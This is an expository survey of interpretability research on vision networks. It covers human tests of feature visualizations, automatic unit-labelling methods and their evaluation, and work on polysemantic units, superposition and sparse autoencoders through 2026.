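Almost every claim that a unit detects a particular feature began with someone looking at a set of images, deciding what they had in common and naming the unit after it. The images were either photographs that strongly activated the unit or feature visualizations. In late 2020, researchers began to measure whether such images help people predict what a unit will do. Others wrote programs to name units, and then had to work out how to judge the names.

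### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict which of two photographs would excite a unit more. Each trial used one unit of InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. Participants saw nine reference images that excited the unit strongly and nine that excited it very little. They then chose between two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, so guessing would be right half the time.

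Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the reference images were feature visualizations and 92 per cent when they were photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 72 per cent with feature visualizations and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

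Visualizations are therefore informative about a unit, but less so than photographs. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that researchers mostly want to explain how units respond to natural images. They also warned that they had designed the task to maximize performance, and that results might be worse for test images with less extreme activations.

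### Covering part of a photograph

The supposed advantage of feature visualization over photographs is that it separates what excites a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this advantage directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

Researchers took photographs that strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They covered a square in each copy, placing it where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw both copies and had to choose the one that excited the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to dogs' heads should choose the copy with the head visible.

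The study recruited 323 crowd workers and used 50 for each of five conditions. Workers given feature visualizations as references chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 66 to 67 per cent with photographs, with a mixture of both, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the decisive spot. With no references, workers still scored 60 per cent. A simple rule, choosing the version that left the main object uncovered, scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

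Some of this poor performance is due to the task. The squares were all the same size, so they could not always cover exactly what mattered, and in some trials the two versions differed little in activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. But these difficulties applied to every condition, so they do not explain why visualizations gave no advantage over photographs. The study found no evidence that visualizations are better than photographs for separating a cause from the things that usually accompany it.

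### Larger networks and harder questions

Both studies used a network from 2014. Later networks with more units might be easier to interpret, since fewer features would have to share each unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

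People scored about 80 per cent on all the networks when given photographs as references. None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and two of the newest designs were slightly harder. Visualizations helped less than photographs on every network tested with both.

They then made the task harder for two of the networks. The original test photographs came from the very ends of a unit's activation range. In the first harder version, the photograph that activated the unit more strongly came from around the 99th percentile, so it still produced a stronger response than about 99 per cent of images did. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were visualizations.

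This is the most damaging result for naming units after their top images. A unit's activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so there was no obvious reason to expect different behaviour at the 99th percentile. People had learned what the unit did at its highest activations but little about what it did at lower ones. The evidence on curve unit 379 was also strong only at high activations.

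Zimmermann and colleagues also stated an assumption that most detector reports left implicit, that features line up with single units. They noted that people beat chance, which suggests that the assumption is not entirely misguided but does not rule out other arrangements. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the unit may have no simple function or the images may fail to show the function it has.

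### Getting the answer by elimination

In 2026, a control experiment revealed a flaw in the two-photograph task. Participants can choose the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to, because they also see images that barely excite it. If those images are full of corn and one of the two test photographs shows corn, the other is probably the right answer. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants had already said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

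Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. The replacements should reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still scored 60.0 per cent on units from ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 per cent on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants). Borowski and colleagues had missed this effect because their condition without references removed both sets of images.

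In the 2023 study, people scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, these scores are gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. The reversal depends on how the baselines are taken into account, though. As a share of the maximum possible gain, the results are 58 per cent for ResNet-50 (23 of 40 points) and 57 per cent for ViT-B/32 (26.4 of 46.4 points), which makes the two networks practically equal. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point gap does not show which network is easier to interpret. The other seven networks have no corrected scores, so the finding that size makes no difference is also less certain.

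Photographs kept their advantage over visualizations even when participants had no weakly activating images to help them rule out an answer, so elimination does not explain it. When Borowski and colleagues showed only a single strongly activating image, participants answered correctly 73 per cent of the time with photographs and about 65 per cent with visualizations.

### Pointing and describing

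Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the choice between two photographs. In one of two new tasks, participants saw a visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where a feature was active, then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. A click scored 50 if the feature's activation at that point equalled its average over the image, and 100 if it equalled the peak. In the other task, participants described the feature in a sentence, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the images and one another.

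The study covered six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are large networks meant for reuse in many tasks. Of these, CLIP and SigLIP were trained on captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone. After quality checks, the researchers had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The larger of the two label-trained networks, which matched the foundation models in size, had a median clicking score of 86, compared with about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3 and about 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. Descriptions of the larger network's features also matched the images better and agreed more with one another. The smaller label-trained network scored 80, about the same as CLIP and DINOv3, so the scores do not clearly separate label-trained networks from foundation models.

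Colin and colleagues also report that a network's interpretability is unrelated to how well it performs on other tasks, but they tested only six networks, too few to establish this. The correlation between accuracy at outlining objects and how well descriptions matched images was −0.77, which would be strong if it held up but was not statistically significant. They found better evidence that features active in only a small part of the image were easier to locate and describe.

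People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet these had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. Anyone who names a feature because its images seem to make obvious sense could be similarly overconfident.

The researchers tested directions instead of single units, because they regarded individual units as too likely to respond to several unrelated things. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Comparing the directions' scores with those of the earlier studies therefore can't show whether units have become easier or harder to interpret.

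### How a network processes a visualization

A visualization might also excite a unit by a different route than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known category. For the cat unit, for example, they compared how its visualization and photographs of cats activated every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different categories.

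The similarity score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, meaning that in those layers a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a visualization of a cat as to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

That goes further than the experiment supports. A plain drawing of a curve would probably also produce very different activations from a photograph in most of a layer's units, but it would still show what excites a curve detector. The experiment covers last-layer units, whose visualizations pass through the whole network, while the curve and high-low frequency detectors are only four or five layers from the pixels. For units late in a network, the experiment does give good reason to doubt that a striking visualization shows what drives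 the unit on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could learn in principle from the images that excite a unit most and least. Suppose two units both respond most to the same picture of a lamp, with an activation of 10, and least to the same picture of a blank wall, with an activation of 0. On a picture of a jellyfish, one gives 0 and the other 9. No one could tell from the lamp and the wall which unit responds to jellyfish. The researchers proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation on a new picture from these two images is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between the extremes, which is 5 here. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

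The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions, for example that the unit's response is a straight-line function of a single input number. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained units may be much better behaved. Borowski and colleagues' participants made good predictions from visualizations, at least near the extremes. Still, the proof means that a visualization alone can't be treated as evidence that a unit has no second function.

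Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes.

### What the curve and frequency claims lose

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore and other methods to confirm. The curve project largely did this, so its evidence from drawings and from the weights still holds despite their criticism. The criticism does more to weaken the claim that the curve units have no second function, because that claim rested partly on the visualizations.

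High-low frequency detectors are in a similar position, because artificial patterns confirmed what the visualizations had suggested. The criticism can also apply indirectly to how weights are interpreted. A positive weight shows that one unit excites another, but describing the connection as "edge detectors contribute to a boundary detector" depends on both labels being right. Schubert and colleagues tested the inputs to the frequency detectors with single-frequency images, which supports the labels for those inputs. They did not test the boundary units that use the detectors in the same way.

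In CLIP, the labels for the Trump and East Africa units have support from images across each unit's activation range. The estimate that most units in a layer are interpretable is more open to doubt because it depends on the researchers' own judgement. People can evidently form a clear impression of a unit from its images and still predict its ordinary behaviour badly.

### Programs that name units

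Naming thousands of units by hand is slow, and Network Dissection could only choose from a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which learned from people's descriptions to write a short phrase for each unit. *DeViL* (2023), a later system that used the same data, reports that the collection has more than 50,000 descriptions, each written by someone who had looked at a unit's top 15 images with the active regions highlighted.

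MILAN favors phrases that are much more probable given a unit's image regions than they are overall. Suppose "an animal" has a probability of 0.20 given the regions and 0.10 overall, while "dog noses" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001. "An animal" is the more probable phrase given the regions, but it is only twice as probable as it is overall, while "dog noses" is 50 times as probable. MILAN would tend to choose "dog noses", depending on an adjustable setting that controls how heavily it penalizes common phrases.

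The published examples show that small differences in wording can change a label's meaning. For one unit in an image generator, the human label was "noses" and MILAN's was "dog noses". For another, the human label was "fruit, insects, food" and MILAN's was "food". If the human label was right about insects, MILAN's label omits a possible second function.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units without human descriptions. It uses CLIP to score how well each concept in a list fits each image in a set. It also records the unit's average activation on every image, and picks the concept whose scores follow those activations most closely. If a unit is active on two photographs of lamps and inactive on photographs of a dog and a beach, "lamp" will match its activations better than "bedroom" as long as CLIP scores only one of the lamp photographs as a bedroom. The concept list can be as long as the user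 likes, but any mistakes CLIP makes carry over into the labels.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*CoSy* (2024) proposed a way to compare labelling methods. An image generator produces pictures of the concept a label names, and the researchers check whether these activate the unit more than random images do. The pictures are new and can show concepts that no labelled collection contains. However, the method tests only whether the unit responds to the labelled concept, so a label can pass while leaving out most of what the unit does.

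*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary unit that fires for pets. In a larger version of this example, with 10,000 photographs, the unit fires on all 300 that show pets (200 dogs and 100 cats) and does not fire on the 1,200 that show wild animals.

| Label | Photographs that fit | Precision: firing photographs that fit (%) | Recall: fitting photographs on which the unit fires (%) | IoU |
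|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 33 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 300 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1,500 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

"Animal" has perfect precision and low recall. Every photograph that makes the unit fire shows an animal, but the unit ignores four-fifths of the animals. "Cat" has the opposite fault. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires.)

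Judging a label by the unit's top images measures only precision, so for a unit that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet". Raters checked the labels from Network Dissection this way, and Zhou and colleagues measured their scene network's detectors the same way in 2014. A test with generated images measures mainly recall, on which "cat" scores as well as "pet". "Lamp" would also pass this test as a label for a unit that responds to lamps and jellyfish, so the test cannot measure purity.

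Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for methods that score how well a label fits a unit. They started with a label that fits and unmarked a random half of the images marked as showing the concept, which makes the label too narrow. Then, starting again from the original label, they doubled the number of marked images by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

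Most failures came from rare concepts. If a unit fires on one photograph in 1,000, a label that fits no photograph still agrees with the unit 99.9 per cent of the time. Deleting or adding a few marks then barely changes the score. Correlation also outperformed the other methods at picking the right labels for units whose function the researchers already knew, such as those in a network's last layer.

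IoU's success supports its use in Network Dissection, but not the method's cut-off of 0.04. The score's ability to distinguish "pet" from "animal" is of little help if the researcher accepts any label that reaches that cut-off.

### Automatic labelling in 2026

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) revises the label after testing it, which the earlier programs did not do. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program records how strongly they excite the unit. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another concept, usually ten times. For one unit, the search started from labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the winning labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

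The team tested 100 units in each of six networks. On *CoSy*'s main measure, LINE scored 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.84. A score of 0.95 means that a picture generated from LINE's label excited the unit more than a random image did about 95 per cent of the time. LINE has an advantage on this test because it searches for labels whose generated pictures excite the unit, and it used the same image generator as the test. With a different generator, its score fell but was still higher than those of the other methods.

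Because *CoSy*'s measures fail Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, Zaigrajew and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each unit's activations and how well its label fitted each image in a dataset. LINE again came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect and 1 for a perfect match. At 0.05, the label accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in a unit's activation.

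Some of that weakness must come from the test, because another network judged how well labels fitted images, and most images in a dataset have nothing to do with any given label. Even so, the best labels available name something that reliably excites the unit but predict almost nothing about its activity across ordinary images. Zaigrajew and colleagues take the ranking as evidence that LINE's labels fit the whole range of activations, but a top score of 0.05 is weak support for that. They acknowledge that, for a unit with several functions, the search may focus on only one.

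They found some causal evidence for individual labels. When they used an image editor to remove a volcano or a steam train from a photograph, the units with those labels almost stopped responding. In other cases the editor failed to remove the object or left marks behind, and they could not tell whether the label or the edit was at fault.

An older problem with top images is that different things often appear in them together. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects automatic labels in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, again for features from sparse autoencoders. They gave a blank white image to systems that join an image network to a language model, added one feature to the image network's activations and asked the language model what it saw. For one feature, the label based on top images was a bird on a branch among blossoms, but with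 the blank image the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries.

In each of two systems, the researchers then inspected the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. When the labelling program was given top images with heatmaps laid over them, it described an animal for 125 features that responded to the background. When it was given only the active regions, with everything else covered, the number fell to 23 in one system and 19 in the other. Hiding the surroundings therefore prevents much of this mistake, but these counts cannot be used to estimate how common it is overall, because the researchers chose features on which the methods disagreed.

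Labels from the blank image alone did worse on most measures than labels from top images, and combining the two generally worked best. Top images are evidence about what activates a feature, while the blank-image method shows what the language model outputs when the feature is active, which is evidence about how later parts of the system use it.

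## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2020 to 2026

A short label can fully describe a unit only if the unit has one function. In *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues reported units in InceptionV1 that seemed to have several functions. They called these units polysemantic and suggested that the network was storing some features across many units. Over the next six years, researchers largely shifted from studying single units to studying directions, which are weighted sums of units. Szegedy and colleagues had compared directions with single units in 2013.

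### A unit for cats and cars

Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the explanation that it responds to something these share, such as an outline, because feature visualization produced images of cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the unit responded only to a shared outline, whiskers and chrome should not have made it fire more strongly, and the images should have shown only the outline.

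The argument has a gap, because a unit this deep in the network gets its input from units that already respond to fur, eyes and metal. Even if the unit combined those inputs to detect a shape, the synthesized images might still contain fur and metal, since these would most easily excite the inputs.

Polysemantic units were a serious problem for the Circuits project because its main method was to read algorithms from the weights. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

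A circuit for cars suggested why polysemantic units exist. One unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, it feeds several units that mainly detect dogs, and no unit is dedicated to cars. Since the network already had a pure car detector and then mixed its output with other features, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was useful in some way. They called it superposition. Spreading the car feature over existing units frees a unit for something else, and a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

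This evidence comes from weights. It would be stronger if ablating the dog units also made the network worse at recognizing cars.

Estimates of how many units are polysemantic depend heavily on the method. Mu and Andreas looked only at the highest activations and judged 31 per cent of their sampled units polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues included weaker activations and put the figure at about 85 per cent. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) reports that later layers of a ResNet-50 scored much higher than early ones on a polysemanticity index. But part of the index measures how well a unit's top images match labelled categories, so an early-layer unit that mixed two textures might score low simply because no category describes them.

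### Three features in two units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied superposition in small networks trained on artificial data with known features. When features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the networks could store more features than they had dimensions, but the features interfered with each other.

Three features in two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose lamps, cars and dogs each have a direction in the space of the two units' activations, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

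- lamp: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dog: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their directions add up. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. For a picture of a car, the car total is (−0.5)² + 0.87² ≈ 1, while the lamp and dog totals are both −0.5. These two become zero, so only the car remains.

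| Present in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Lamp recovered | Car recovered | Dog recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and dog | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1's activation rises for lamps and falls for cars and dogs. Unit 2's activation rises for cars and falls for dogs. Someone who looked only at the images that activate each unit most would call them a lamp detector and a car detector, and would conclude that the network did not represent dogs.

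Interference appears only when two or more of the three things occur together. When a car and a dog appear together, the next layer recovers each at half strength, and when all three appear, it recovers nothing. If each thing independently appears in 1 per cent of images, two or more coincide in only about three images in 10,000. Giving one unit to cars and the other to dogs would miss the lamps in 100 images out of 10,000, so sharing is much better. If each thing appeared in half of all images, sharing would be slightly worse, with squared errors in the three recovered values totalling 0.56 per image on average, compared with 0.50 for a network that ignored lamps.

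The example needs units that can take negative values, which most units in InceptionV1 cannot. In the car circuit, cars would instead raise the activations of several dog units in a pattern that no dog produces.

Polysemantic units do not by themselves prove superposition, a distinction made in the title of the research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Rotating a layer, as Network Dissection did, also produces axes with mixed responses, without adding features or causing interference.

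### Training a sparse autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for them. It takes a layer's activations x, usually at one image position, and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, often called a dictionary:

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i · d_i

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ f_i

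Here f_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its direction. The autoencoder learns the weights e_i, the directions d_i and the constants c_i and b. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the copy x̂. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The researcher chooses the number of features, usually several times the number of units, and λ, which sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The directions need a fixed length, or the penalty needs an equivalent correction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

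In the two-unit layer, the activations for a car are (−0.5, 0.87). Reconstructing them from directions along the two unit axes takes a total feature activation of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, while using a single direction for cars takes only 1. The penalty is therefore lower with the car direction, and if images of single objects are common, training tends to find the lamp, car and dog directions.

### The missing curve detectors

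Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. For mixed3b, she used only the branch with five-by-five filters, where the curve units are. She trained the autoencoders on 5 billion activations, oversampling positions where the layer was strongly active, and examined each feature using images that activated it at ten different levels.

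She repeated the earlier test with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations in several of the gaps between those units.

One of the "double curve" units split mainly into three features. Two responded to single curves, one for each of the unit's two orientations, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature's highest activation fell and the single-curve features' highest activations rose. This fits the idea that the unit holds two features in superposition. But the result depends on λ, which the researcher chooses, and nothing outside the autoencoder establishes which value is right.

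Gorton also found clearer features behind units that had been hard to label. One unit in the second layer, which earlier researchers had failed to categorize, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. A mixed3b unit that detects boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. She thinks these examples are representative, but she did not measure how often the method improves on individual units.

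The network may not store the curve features that fill gaps as separate items. If one unit prefers curves at 0 degrees and its neighbour prefers 45, a curve at 22 degrees excites both moderately, and a direction halfway between the two units responds to it best. An autoencoder can learn that direction, and many others between them, from two ordinary detectors. The curve units had earlier been criticised for breaking up one continuous representation of orientation, and Fel, Kowal and Byun extend that criticism to SAE features in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*.

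### Features and their rotated copies

Researchers had found the families of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors by hand. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) automated the search by showing InceptionV1 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images). She then trained a modified autoencoder, called a group crosscoder, to use the original image's activations to predict the activations at the matching position in all 32 versions. Each feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version.

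Rotating a feature amounts to rearranging its blocks. Gorton compared two features by trying every rotation and reflection of one and keeping the closest match, so two curve features with different orientations count as nearly identical. In a map based on these comparisons, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families already proposed for mixed3b. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetry, with a curve feature matching itself only after a full turn and a line feature after half a turn.

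An ordinary sparse autoencoder gave less distinct clusters, but the comparison was biased towards the crosscoder. Gorton compared the ordinary features without trying rotations, so a left-facing curve and a right-facing one could end up far apart. The symmetry result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that choice.

### Do people find directions easier to interpret?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single units with directions in activation space, using a version of the two-photograph task. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully, and tested 80 units from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to find ten directions in the layer's activations. They kept the direction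 that was most often the strongest on those images.

| Experiment | Units, correct (%) | Directions, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50, contrasting images matched by category | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG-16, contrasting images matched by category | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Matching the categories of the strongly and weakly activating photographs only partly stopped people from answering by elimination. They still did better with directions than with units, and accuracy rose in deeper layers for directions but showed no significant trend for units.

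Part of this advantage may come from how the directions were chosen. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, one of ten directions fitted to its top images will probably select mostly cats or mostly cars, and a more uniform set of images is easier to match. Directions are still useful for describing what a unit responds to, but their advantage does not show that the network computes with those particular directions. Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive each network's scores were to each direction and unit. Directions mattered about as much as units in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG-16.

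They also measured how far a direction was spread over units, using

score = (√p − Σ|d_j| / √Σd_j²) / (√p − 1)

where p is the number of units and d_j the direction's weight on unit j. A direction that lies on a single unit scores 1, and one spread evenly over all the units scores 0. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40. The real weights are uneven, but few of these directions can be close to a single unit. This agrees with Net2Vec, where most concepts needed several units.

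### Splitting a unit without changing the network

An autoencoder's copy of a layer is never perfect, so replacing the real activations with the copy usually lowers the network's accuracy. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by splitting each unit into subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original. They collect the inputs that excite a unit most and, for each input, calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. If fur and whisker units drive the unit on some inputs, and wheel and metal units drive it on others, the contributions form two clusters. Each cluster becomes a subunit and receives the weights that matter most to it. Weights that don't clearly belong to one subunit are divided equally among the subunits.

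The researchers tested the method on the last layer of the vision transformer DINOv2. In the table, "coherence" is the similarity of the images that most excite a unit or feature, measured in the network's own representation. "Prediction" is how well a one-concept description predicts activation across all test images. "Accuracy" is classification accuracy after the method has replaced the layer's activations.

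| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Basic SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

Newer autoencoders clearly outperformed the units, but the basic design, which is closest to the loss above, had much less coherent features and barely improved prediction. Switching from units to learned directions therefore does not guarantee clearer features. Bağcı and colleagues based the coherence score partly on work by Pach and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that autoencoder features in vision-language models were more likely than units to have a single meaning.

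DUNE's results are also some evidence against the view that units are the wrong place to start, because every subunit is part of a single unit. DUNE improves purity but does not solve exclusivity, because it splits each unit separately and subunits of different units may therefore encode the same concept.

### One network, many dictionaries

If the features belong to the network, retraining the autoencoder should produce the same features. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data and matched the resulting directions. The average similarity was 86.9 per cent for the Archetypal SAE, which was designed to be stable, and lower for the other autoencoders. DUNE reached 91.7 per cent, but it has no random starting weights, which removes one source of variation between runs.

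An autoencoder with more features in its dictionary often divides a broad feature into narrower ones, as when "boundary" becomes "boundary with fur" and "boundary in general". Researchers call this feature splitting, and because of it they can't say definitively how many features a layer has.

The autoencoder's loss can also produce features of its own. In the two-unit example, a lamp and a car together give (0.5, 0.87). Reproducing this with the lamp and car directions takes a total activation of 2, but a single direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would need only 1. If lamps and cars often appeared together, the penalty would favour a "lamp with car" feature even if the network stored the two separately. Researchers have also obtained interpretable-looking features from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the structure an autoencoder finds may therefore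 come from the data rather than from anything the network has learned to compute.

Even good features may not correspond one to one with concepts. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a vision transformer's representations of ten ImageNet categories. They measured how well features identified each category using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In one autoencoder, the best single feature for tench, a kind of fish, scored 0.45. Requiring five features to be active together raised the score to 0.77. Single features did better in another type of autoencoder, which keeps only the few strongest features on each input, so whether a concept has its own feature depends partly on the autoencoder's design.

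The usual images can mislead researchers about features as well as units. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features in a CLIP vision transformer, where attention moves information across the image. A "despair" feature was most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused the activation. They inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and found such mismatches most often at layer 22, in about 14 per cent of the features.

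Fel and colleagues object to treating a feature as a single direction. In DINOv3, one of their blocks of directions responds to arches, and the position within the block changes smoothly from the foot of the arch to its top. Most of the 32,000 blocks used the equivalent of two to four of their 16 dimensions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would have to represent the arch with one direction, losing the variation, or with several that look unrelated.

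### Networks trained to have single-meaning units

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a feature is an artefact when they don't know the network's true components. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a network whose true components are known. It is a small language model trained on children's stories, so its results may not carry over to vision. Some of its layers have 8,192 units each, and only the eight most active keep their output at any time. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers might train networks without polysemantic units, and this is one way to attempt it.

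To test the units, a separate language model described each one from the text that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge whether new passages would activate it. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 61 per cent for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well and 67 per cent for an ordinary network with the same number of units, so most of the improvement came from limiting how many units could be active. This limit makes prediction worse unless the layers are wider. The researchers estimate that a network with eight active units needs about 2.3 times as many units in total as one with 64 active units to predict text equally well.

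They then trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. On average, the closest learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with a unit's true output direction (1 is a perfect match). A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. This is direct evidence that an autoencoder can copy a layer fairly well and still miss the parts that produced it.

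In another experiment, a smaller, ordinary layer learned to imitate the sparse one. Each of its units mixed about 150 of the original units. This supports the main idea of superposition, since units with fairly clear meanings became mixed when the network had to fit the same computation into a smaller layer.

### Components that are not units

An autoencoder feature is still a form of localization. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which popularized the method for language models, describes the goal as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole. This is decomposition in the sense of Bechtel and Richardson, who also allow a component to be spread out in space, so a direction across 100 units can qualify. A researcher who assigns "curve at 22 degrees" to such a direction no longer treats the unit as the component, but still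 assigns one function to one component.

Directions require different evidence from units, however. Units exist before anyone studies the network, and a researcher can count them and switch them off. Even a layer of two units has infinitely many directions, and an autoencoder picks out a few by a rule that the researcher wrote. To show that a direction is a component of the network, researchers need to show that later layers respond specifically to it. This is harder when the results change with the sparsity coefficient λ or the dictionary size.

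Blocks of directions come closer to complex localization, because several directions together represent one feature. All of these methods assume that features can be separated and that the interference between them is small enough to ignore. None treats the layer as an integrated system, in which subfunctions cannot be assigned to parts.

### A second reading of unit 4e:55

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for polysemantic units and superposition. The essay returned to unit 4e:55. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks cat faces and car fronts excite the unit because both contain a pointed, V-shaped contour. Fox faces and V-shaped flames also excite it, while rounded shapes lower its activation.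 Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the unit fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

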